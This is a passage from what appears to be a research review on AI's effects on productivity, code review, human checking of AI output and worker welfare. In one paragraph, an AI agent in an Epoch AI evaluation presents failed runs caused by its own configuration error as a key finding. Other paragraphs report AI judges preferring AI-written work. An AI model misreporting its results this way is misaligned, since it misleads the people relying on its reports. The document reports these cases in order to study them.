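If pull requests hardly got longer, worse drafts are a natural explanation for slower reviews. Chen and Stratton favour this explanation, and their model lets AI affect both the quality of code and the speed of writing it. Their finding that a larger share of changes needed revision is consistent with worse drafts. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. But reviewers who trust AI-written code less will ask more questions about code of the same quality, and AI tools make it easier to write comments. Having the same people review old and new code blind would separate these causes.

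Adding reviewers would shorten a review queue caused by a high volume of drafts. But if poor drafts are causing the queue, a manager could help more by asking authors to check their own work first, since each draft that fails review takes up a reviewer's time at least twice.

Stricter rules would also slow review. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-generated code caused outages, the firm required a senior colleague to approve all such code. That leaves the work to a few busy people, so the wait grows even if the code is as good as before. Such rules probably aren't the main cause of slower review at most firms, because they should lengthen the wait for review much more than the review itself, and the two grew by nearly the same percentage. Woodruff also notes that this was one story from 21 interviews.

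The missing output may simply be late. Code written in March may not reach customers until September, and in Demirer and colleagues' data the effect on releases built up gradually instead of jumping at adoption. Quartz (2026) makes the same point about autonomous agents, which became widely available only in mid-2025. A delay would explain the higher estimate in Chen and Stratton's November version, but so would better agents. If delay is the cause, completed tasks should keep rising at firms that adopted early, even if their tools stay the same, whereas a lasting shortage of reviewers would make completed tasks level off.

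Firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on slow legal and security approvals that have little to do with a firm's growth. But a firm that expects a busy year might push those approvals through faster, and it would have produced more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for a similar problem by studying developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Their commits were still up by 23% months later. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so a burst of enthusiasm probably explains at most 23%. That is far below the 109% increase for interactive agents but closer to the 36% for autocomplete, which makes the autocomplete figures, and the elasticity based on them, less certain.

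Finally, counting completed tasks may miss some of the value. A developer could use AI to tidy old code, try three designs before choosing one, or write tests that prevent a failure next year, and none of this would add a completed task. The count can also miss losses. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 62% felt their reviews had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. A firm that trains fewer people through review may be short of qualified reviewers in a few years.

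These explanations are compatible. Selection and wordy code inflate the measured increase in coding, while delays and uncounted benefits hide some of the increase in output, so the true pass-through is probably higher than the published figures imply. But none of them easily explains why both the wait for review and the review itself took so much longer, so the evidence is stronger for a shortage of reviewing time than for any particular pass-through rate.

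### Are reviewers just approving everything?

An overloaded reviewer can let the queue grow or approve changes without reading them, which is often called rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping would make review look fast while more errors reached customers. Woodruff had written that most teams rubber-stamped changes, but withdrew the claim after reading the November paper. Reviews at the firms in that paper took longer and included more comments, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

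The longer reviews and extra comments are better evidence of added work for reviewers than slow approval, which alone would prove little because a change can wait for three days and then get ten seconds of attention. Most of the firms had AI review tools, but people still wrote most of the comments.

If AI really does produce worse drafts, the steady number of bug reports suggests that reviewers are catching a larger share of the errors. Suppose a team used to submit 100 changes a month, 20% were bad, and reviewers caught 60% of the bad ones, so 8 got through. If the team now submits 136 changes and 20% are still bad, reviewers have to catch 71% of the bad ones to keep the number at 8. If 30% are bad, they have to catch 80%, and if they still caught only 60%, about 16 would get through. The number of bug reports may also be steady because the drafts are not much worse, or because nobody has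 found the new bugs yet.

Woodruff concludes that the typical firm now reviews code more carefully, but the labour figures don't clearly support this. Review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so the effort per line hardly changed. Reviews may take more days because they involve more rounds, with waits between them. On these figures, the average firm has kept up its standard of review by taking people away from coding.

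Averages can also hide teams that gave up on thorough review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least half the time, and one interviewee said many people approve changes as a formality. This doesn't contradict Chen and Stratton, because reviewers could be spending more time on each change and still feel that it isn't enough.

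Data from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams' work, are more worrying. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises Faros's 2025 figures for 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%, and their organisations delivered software no faster or more reliably. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites later Faros data in which merges without review rose by 31.3% and incidents per pull request rose sharply. He notes that Faros sells products in this market. Its customers may differ from Jellyfish's, and firms that pay for either service probably manage their reviews more carefully than most.

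Counts of incidents and bug reports also measure different things. A firm could receive the usual number of complaints about small faults while serious failures became more frequent, and Chen and Stratton's data don't include outages. Their results are good evidence against widespread rubber-stamping at the firms they studied, but weaker evidence that the software is as safe as before.

### What faster review could be worth

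Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate output up to 2031. Software output grows by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but grows by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year.

These are projections from a model fitted to a short period of rapid change, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap between them follows the same logic as the elasticity table, in which a shortage at one stage matters more as the others improve. The gap also gives firms a strong reason to speed up review. They could do that through better drafts, smaller changes and clearer tests, or by raising the limit for automatic approval and setting reviewers speed targets. Woodruff points out that a chart of approval times looks the same in both cases. The simulated gain of 341.4% is worth having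 only if the faster reviews still find the errors.

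## Deciding what people should check

A firm that can't read everything its AI tools produce has to choose what its people will read. It can leave some cases to AI, look quickly at everything and closely at a few items, or check only the end of a long piece of work. It can also try to make each check faster, or give some of the checking to another AI. The best choice depends on how often the AI is wrong, how long a check takes and how much harm a missed error does.

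### Leaving the confident cases to AI

Under selective automation, AI decides the cases it is sure about and people decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) tested this on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About two-thirds were. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true.

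The researchers estimated a single curve, V(x), instead of testing every possible way to divide cases between AI and people and to decide how much of the AI's assessment people see. V(x) is the share of statements people judge correctly when they see a probability of x. The researchers assumed that this share depends only on the number people see. If so, V and the AI's own probabilities are enough to predict the accuracy of any arrangement. Economists call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

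An AI that picks the likelier answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A case should go to a person only if V(x) is higher than that. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and the resulting curve includes these points:

| Probability people see | AI alone is right | People are right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | People |
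| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI only when its probability was between 33% and 69%. The rule leaves all other cases to the AI only because these people would do no better on them, so the AI may still be unreliable there. At 69%, for example, it is wrong almost a third of the time. Professional fact-checkers might do better than the AI on those cases.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new people tried several arrangements. The times in the table below are averages over all statements, including those AI decided alone.

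| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 s |

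The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for every arrangement tested.

Under selective automation, people see only the cases the AI is unsure about, and they learn almost nothing from a probability of 55%. Showing them the AI's probability raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. When the probability is informative, people don't make full use of it, mainly because they are overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points when people decide every case, while getting them to weigh the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability.

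If the law or public opinion requires a person to make every decision, it is worth showing them the probability, since doing so raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked just as well as the exact number.

The most accurate arrangement got 16 more statements right per 1,000 than the AI alone and took 5.6 hours of people's time, or about 21 minutes per extra right answer. That might be worthwhile for a newspaper, but it might not be for a social network with millions of posts. Having people decide everything with the AI's help took over 12 hours per 1,000 statements and was less accurate than the AI alone.

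The researchers also used V to predict what a newer model would change. On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access is right 86.4% of the time. The best arrangement would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people worked at the same pace as before, each extra right answer would take about 25 minutes, nearly the same as with GPT-4o, but people would have far fewer errors to correct. These predictions assume that people respond to a 2026 model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

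Selective automation fails when the AI is confident but wrong, because nobody checks those cases. If a tool is right only 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 95%, it will let through four times as many errors as the firm expects. The experiment also counted all errors equally, whereas a hospital should probably check a drug dose even when the AI is sure of it. Checking a small random sample of the automated cases would show whether the AI is still right as often as its probabilities imply.

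Many tools give no usable probability for a long document, but a firm can still choose which types of task to automate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work. The best models met 65% of the standards for employees, so someone still had to find and fix the mistakes. But the group removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

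### A quick look at many, a full check of a few

Even when the AI gives no probability, people can often spot suspicious items at a glance. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models a process that screens many items with little effort and then checks a few in full, as a scientist might scan a hundred abstracts and repeat one experiment.

Suppose a firm gets 1,000 AI drafts, 50 of them bad, and has time for 100 full checks, which always reveal a bad draft. If it picks drafts at random, it finds about 5 bad ones. Suppose instead that someone first looks at each draft for half a minute and flags 70% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones. That gives about 178 flagged drafts, 35 of them bad, so 100 full checks among them find about 20. The quick looks take about eight hours. If a full check takes 15 minutes, spending those hours on 33 more random checks would find fewer than two additional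 bad drafts.

Flagging also raises the share of checked drafts that are bad from one in twenty to one in five. This should help the checkers, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Lei You proves a limit on how much screening can help. The original result concerns information gained, but the same proof gives a limit on the number of bad drafts found:

bad drafts found ≤ B × p + 0.59 × √(J × K × B)

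Here K is the number of drafts screened, B the number of full checks, and p the share of drafts that are bad. J is the quality of the screening, measured as the number of bits by which a quick look reduces uncertainty about whether a draft is bad. The first term is what random checks would find, and the second is the most that screening can add. Because of the square root, screening four times as many drafts can at most double the second term.

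In the example, J is about 0.05 and the limit is 47 bad drafts, but this screen finds only 20. The formula gives an upper limit, so a firm shouldn't use it as a forecast.

Screening more drafts can stop helping well before the ceiling. With a yes-or-no flag, the first 560 or so drafts supply enough flagged ones for all 100 checks, and screening the rest doesn't help those checks find more errors. A graded score is better because the firm can check the most suspicious drafts first. But if scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of drafts average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth 2.7 and the top thousandth 3.4, so each tenfold increase in screening adds less. Extra screening is still worthwhile when a few items stand out much more than a bell curve would predict, such as a report that cites a court case nobody can find. A firm can test whether more screening helps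 by doubling the number of drafts it screens and seeing whether the most suspicious ones contain more errors.

The theory suits a search for promising ideas better than quality control. A scientist can ignore the ideas that don't get a full check, but in this example a firm that sends out all its drafts still sends out about 30 bad ones. Screening also works only when problems are visible. Polished writing used to suggest that somebody had taken care over the work, but AI now lets people produce it with little effort.

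### Checking once at the end

An AI agent can gather data, analyse them and write a report, and its user can check each step or only the finished report. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call a run of steps that AI completes without anyone checking in between an AI chain. The user checks the last output, and if it is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is

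time for one check / chance that every step succeeds

The next table uses this formula to show the expected minutes of checking for a chain in which one check takes 10 minutes and all steps are equally reliable.

| Steps | 95% reliable, check each step | 95% reliable, check at the end | 80% reliable, check each step | 80% reliable, check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | 13 | 63 | 31 |
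| 10 | 105 | 17 | 125 | 93 |
| 20 | 211 | 28 | 250 | 867 |

When each step is 95% reliable, one check at the end saves most of the time. At 80%, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about once in 87 attempts, so the user would be much better off checking each step.

It can even make sense for a chain of AI steps to include one that AI does badly. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a person who does the first two steps by hand, in 25 and 6 minutes (the units are arbitrary), and uses AI only for the third needs 35.4 minutes in total. Chaining all three steps takes 15.6 minutes, even though AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. The chain needs about four attempts on average, but each requires only a four-minute check, and the person avoids 31 minutes of work by hand.

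The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, doing everything by hand takes the least time, 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well come one after the other, AI can do both before a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

Data on how people use AI fit this pattern. AI carries out consecutive steps more often than expected by chance, and among similar steps, those surrounded by other AI steps are more likely to be given to AI. The data don't show whether chaining saves people time or lets through more errors.

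The formula assumes that checking the final output takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one, and that the check finds every failure. But a wrong figure from the second step may be hard to notice in a finished report. Suppose that in the ten-step chain with 95% reliability, a check straight after a step catches 60% of errors, but a check at the end catches only 30% of failed chains. Checking every step then takes 103 minutes and leaves an error in 19% of finished reports, while checking once takes 11 minutes and leaves an error in 32%. The single check is still better unless an error wastes more than about 700 minutes. A firm could also add one early check where a mistake would spoil everything that follows, such as after the AI has chosen the data.

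### Making each check cheaper

Smaller units of work are easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which users were better at verifying and steering a data analysis when it was split into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. The AI can still run all the steps without stopping and save the intermediate results, so that the user can open them if the final answer looks odd.

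Automated tests take time to write but almost none to rerun. In Epoch AI's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with the output limit set too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A test that counted empty answers would have exposed the problem immediately. But tests catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for, and if the same AI writes the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can make both wrong.

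Placing sources beside claims saves the reader from searching for evidence. If a report makes 20 factual claims and finding the evidence takes three minutes each, checking them takes an hour. If the relevant passage is next to each claim and takes 30 seconds to read, checking them takes ten minutes. Quoting the passage is better than giving only a link, because a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as it may have done for the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. But sources beside claims don't help the reader notice what the report has left out.

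For mathematics, software can do nearly all of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs for a computer to check. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the author or read thousands of lines of argument. A person still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions and make sure the proof adds no assumptions. If the statement leaves out an important case, Lean will accept a proof that doesn't cover it.

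Even when the statement is right, mathematicians need time to understand the result. They want to know why it is true, which idea made the proof work, and whether that idea would solve other problems. They still have to do this reading themselves, but with Lean they can wait until they know the proof is correct.

The same gap exists in programming. A program can pass every test even if nobody on the team can explain it, as with the developer in Qiao and colleagues' study who had barely opened the files. That may be fine for a program that will run once, but a team that has to change the program every month has only postponed the work of understanding it.

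### Making people think first

Another approach is to slow people down with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. For example, a tool might hide the AI's recommendation until the user has written down their own. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. But in a study with 373 participants on the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong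 suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. People often found the most effective versions the most frustrating or cumbersome.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier example of the 60-minute report, catching a bad draft saves 225 minutes, and a forcing prompt might add, say, five minutes to each report.

| Share of drafts that are bad | Rise in detection rate needed to pay for the prompt |
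|---|---|
| 20% | 11 percentage points |
| 5% | 44 percentage points |
| 2% | More than 100 percentage points |

At 2%, the prompt would waste time even if the author went from catching nothing to catching everything. A firm that improves its AI should therefore remove some of these prompts, or show them only for cases that a screen has flagged. Holstein and colleagues targeted their bonus in a similar way, offering it for working independently when the AI was unsure. People also get used to any prompt that appears every time, and may start typing whatever makes it go away.

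### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read a draft in seconds, and its attention doesn't fade. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews by well-paid experts. Editors and authors had judged the expert reviews unusually good, but the AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than AI about 119 *BMJ Open* articles. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

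Reviewing an AI-written draft is different, because the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the author. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Reviewing with a cheaper model from another company was no better than reviewing with the original one. Song also found gaps in the records of the same-model reviews and had to exclude one set, which makes the comparison less certain. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

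A model from another company isn't fully independent either. Song cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of over 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

AI judges may also favour AI writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that when researchers at Meta had AI judges compare sections of published computer-science papers with AI-written replacements, the judges chose the AI's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Better models may not solve this, since Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own work.

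Part of a model's preference for its own work may come from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions to programming problems over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but the other two models also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Claude's extra preference for its own code disappeared when the researchers made the style of the code uniform. If the same is true of other work, removing stylistic differences before a comparison would help more than choosing a judge from another company, which may have similar tastes. This is much harder to do with essays than with code, because changing an essay's style can change what it says.

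*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers also find faults in correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. A reviewer that can edit the work may also introduce errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes a case in which a reviewer replaced a correct part of a program with code that failed the tests. In the same experiments, reviewing their own drafts had opposite results for Claude and OpenAI's Codex, probably because Claude had already caught most of the errors a second look could find, while Codex had left more.

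A person therefore still has to judge what the AI reviewer flags. Suppose that in the report-writing example, where one draft in five is bad, an AI reviewer flags 57% of the bad drafts and 10% of the good ones. The author catches 60% of the bad drafts she checks, whether or not the AI flagged them.

| Who checks | Author's checking time per report | Net gain if a missed error costs 300 min | Net gain if it costs 600 min |
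|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 10 min | −35 min |
| Author checks only flagged drafts | 3 min | 22 min | −3 min |
| Author checks every draft | 15 min | 22 min | 11 min |

With the lower cost of errors, the AI reviewer saves the author four-fifths of her checking time without reducing the net gain, although more bad reports get through. With the higher cost, relying on it turns a gain into a small loss, so she would do better to read every draft and use the AI's comments as a second opinion. A firm can find out which case applies to it by planting errors and recording which the AI flags, which people catch, and which both miss. Most developers in Newman and colleagues' survey felt that AI made their reviews faster, but that is little evidence about the errors that they and the AI both miss.

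### Choosing a policy

A check is worthwhile if

share of work with errors × share of errors found × loss avoided > cost of the check

In the report-writing example, the left side is 27 minutes and the check takes 15, but a worker who bears little of the loss may still need a reward for checking.

The following table gives a starting point for applying the rule. Reliability means the AI's record on this kind of task, since a model that writes excellent code may be poor at choosing what to put in a chart. The cost of checking includes the time of any experts needed to do it.

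| Cost of an error | Cost of checking | AI's reliability | What people should check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | A small random sample | Labels for holiday photos |
| Low | Low | Low | Everything, at a glance | A picture for a slide |
| Low | High | High | A small random sample, less often | Keywords for an old archive |
| Low | High | Low | Nothing, because the AI shouldn't do this work | A long background paper that few will read |
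| High | Low | High | Everything, using software where possible | Totals on a payroll |
| High | Low | Low | Everything, before the next step begins | Figures copied from scanned contracts |
| High | High | High | Flagged, uncertain and most dangerous cases in full, plus a random sample | Changes to a bank's payment software |
| High | High | Low | Only parts that are easy to verify, with people doing the rest | Advice on an untested point of law |

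## From time saved to welfare

When AI saves someone an hour, they can use it to produce more or to rest, and both are worth something. But saving the hour may have tired them out, let an error through, or left a colleague with more to read. The full sum is:

welfare gain = value of added output + value of added leisure − time spent working with AI − mental effort − harm from missed errors − costs imposed on others

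The output and leisure terms cover the gross time that the AI saves a person. The time they spend asking, checking and redoing is then subtracted at its opportunity cost. National surveys measure net savings, so a researcher who starts from a net figure shouldn't subtract this time again. The calculation should also include the cost of running the AI, though in GDPval this was tiny compared with the cost of checking. All the terms need a common unit, which Lalmohammed's welfare function lacked.

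Suppose the author of the 60-minute report who catches 60% of the bad drafts finds supervising the AI as tiring as four extra minutes of ordinary work. Suppose also that the AI makes her reports wordier, so each of five colleagues spends two more minutes reading each one.

| | Minutes per report |
|---|---|
| Writing time the AI takes over | +60 |
| Asking and checking | −20 |
| Redoing the bad drafts she catches | −7.2 |
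| Extra harm from the errors she misses | −10.8 |
| Fatigue | −4 |
| Colleagues' extra reading | −10 |
| Welfare gain | +8 |

A time log would show that she saved 32.8 minutes. The net gain across everyone is 8 minutes, about a quarter of that, and it would become a loss of two minutes if the report went to ten colleagues. This calculation also gives her minutes the same weight as everyone else's. If she saves them at the end of a slow afternoon, when they are worth half as much, the 8-minute gain becomes a loss equivalent to 8.4 minutes.

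### What wages, profits and hours leave out

Suppose AI cuts a firm's cost of doing a job from $100 to $80. If its competitors can do the same, the price falls by $20, customers get the whole gain, and profits and wages need not change. If the firm has no competitors, its owners may keep the $20. If the workers finish early without telling anyone, they gain leisure, while price, profit and wages stay the same.

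| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The part of the gain that employers pass on to workers | Lower prices, leisure, fatigue |
| Profits | The part that owners keep | Lower prices, and losses that fall on people outside the firm |
| Hours saved | The time the user gets back | What that time is worth, missed errors, other people's time |

Pay is also a poor guide to how people feel about their work. In *But I Like Doing This!*, Gans studies jobs in which people enjoy some tasks and spend unpaid time on them, and concludes that payroll measures are incomplete. A programmer who likes writing code but now spends the day checking an agent's code may earn the same as before but be worse off.

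### Hours saved in the United States

The longest-running national estimate of time saved comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Each round collects about 5,000 responses, which the researchers weight to match the government's main employment survey (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). They remind people who used AI at work how many hours they worked last week, then ask how many more they would have needed to do the same work without it (St. Louis Fed, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*). In principle, the answer already accounts for the time users spent prompting the AI and checking its output, because that time is part of the hours they worked. It leaves out colleagues' time and any errors that nobody has found yet.

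Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that the share of all US work hours that people say they save rose from 1.41% in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults were using generative AI for work in a given week that quarter, and that it assisted 6.3% of work hours. Dividing the share of hours saved by the share of adults using AI gives a saving of about 5.5% for the average user, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The figures also imply that an hour of AI-assisted work replaces about 80 minutes of work without AI, a far smaller speedup than the threefold one that METR's technical workers reported.

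Even if people had turned all of it into output, the increase in time saved since late 2024 would have added only about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in national statistics.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar savings. A quarter of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour that week, and 31% said one to two hours. But the two surveys may agree because people make the same mistake in both. To answer, people have to imagine the week without AI, and METR's developers got that judgment wrong by far more than 5.5%.

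It also matters whether people subtract the time they spend on the tools from the time they say they save. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which AI users reported saving about 11 hours a week but spending more than six on checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If they hadn't already subtracted that time, the net saving is under five hours. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, thinks most people don't realise how much time they spend on the tools to get the savings they report, which suggests they hadn't subtracted it.

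The national figure can keep growing even if models stop improving, because many people who could use AI still don't. Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did the task used AI for it, and the share was never above 70%.

### Where the saved time goes

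Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots seem especially useful, such as teaching, journalism, software development and office work. The paper compares chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

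Two years after the release, the earnings and recorded hours of the two groups had not diverged, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. People who used chatbots daily or reported large gains also showed no effect. *Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the average time saving at 3%. If employers had passed all of that saving on as higher pay, the increase would be visible in the records, but an increase a third that size could have gone undetected.

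Users put most of the saved time back into work. Eighty-five percent said they spent it on other tasks and about 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks at workplaces that promoted chatbots, compared with 8% at workplaces that did not. Roughly 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. A study that times single tasks would not count the time spent on this extra work.

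The Danish study compares users with non-users, so it would miss any change in pay that affected both groups equally. Its data end in December 2024, before coding agents spread. Users who moved to a new occupation did gain, with earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to move the average.

Korean workers seem to have kept more of the time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 of them in May and June 2025. People who had used AI in the past week worked 3.8% less time as a result, although about half of them saved almost nothing. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved and how much more they said they now produced than before.

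Leisure during working hours rose by 1.3 percentage points of time at work, roughly a third of the time saved, so Suh and Oh's conclusion that workers took the gain mainly as leisure seems too strong. They measured leisure as time at work minus time spent working, so respondents didn't have to admit to using AI to take it easy, as Danish respondents would have. The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are people's own guesses, and random errors in those push a correlation towards zero.

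The Korean data do show why output is an incomplete measure. Among people with the same change in output, those who saved ten percentage points more time had job satisfaction 0.39 points higher, on a scale from −5 to +5. Ten per cent more output was associated with job satisfaction only 0.07 points higher. People seem to value an easier day for its own sake, although those who like their jobs may also give higher estimates of the time they save.

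People also save time at home, where no employer records it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. Households that like to research things online had more reason to adopt ChatGPT, so the researchers predicted adoption from 2021 browsing habits and compared households with different predicted adoption. Adopting ChatGPT increased time on leisure sites but didn't change time on productive sites, such as those for education or job search. Since people used ChatGPT mostly alongside productive browsing, the researchers infer that it made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

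If so, the benefit would not appear in wages or profits. Its exact size is doubtful, though, because the estimate implies that adopters' leisure browsing rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, which is hard to attribute to a chatbot alone. The records also cover only home computers, so some of the extra leisure browsing may have replaced time on a phone or outdoors.

### Longer and denser workdays

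Saving time on each task doesn't guarantee a shorter day. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent eight months observing a US technology company with 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews there for a study with Aruna Ranganathan. In an interview with Counts, she describes people taking on work that used to belong to someone else, sending prompts at lunch or in the evening, and running several AI processes during meetings, often without being asked. They enjoyed the momentum at the time but in retrospect felt busier and more stretched. Ye worries that this extra effort will become the new standard. A study of one company can't show how common this pattern is, but it does show how a person could save time on every task without having any more free time.

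*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* cites a much larger analysis, of 164,000 workers at 1,111 employers, in which AI made work faster, denser and more complex.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, looked for the same effect in Americans' time diaries from 2004 to 2023. They compared occupations by how closely their tasks match what AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, being in an occupation three-quarters of the way up this scale, rather than a quarter of the way up, was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and less leisure.

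ChatGPT use alone can't explain a difference that large. A Pew survey that Blank and colleagues cite found that only 20% of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work by February 2024. Even if use was 40 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each user would have had to work over nine extra hours a week to produce the difference. Other changes after the pandemic may have lengthened the same people's working days. The Danish records show no increase in hours, but they probably wouldn't include the time someone spends sending a work prompt from home in the evening.

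Who benefits from a longer day depends on bargaining power. Jiang and colleagues found that workdays lengthened most where workers had few other employers to choose from and where firms competed hard for customers. If a salaried employee works three more hours for the same pay, output per paid hour rises and the firm looks more productive, but the employee loses three hours of leisure, which count as a welfare loss.

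### The mental effort of supervising AI

Consultants at BCG and a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about "brain fry", their term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it. Some described a buzzing feeling, slower decisions or headaches. The share was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

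Supervising AI seems to be the tiring part. In the survey, according to the design site Big Medium, people whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose tools needed little. People felt more productive with a second and third tool, but less productive when they added more. Among academics, the most common complaint from 310 participants in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) was the strain of processing AI output and repeatedly checking it.

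These surveys can't show that AI caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may use more tools, and BCG named AI as the cause in its question. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review, found only three randomised studies, all in healthcare.

AI can also make work less tiring. In the BCG survey, people who used it to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than people who didn't. More JetBrains staff said agents reduced their mental load than said agents increased it. The pilot of AI-drafted replies to patients involved 162 clinicians over five weeks, according to *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers*. Exhaustion fell in that pilot although nobody saved a significant amount of time, so a measure based on hours would put its benefit at zero.

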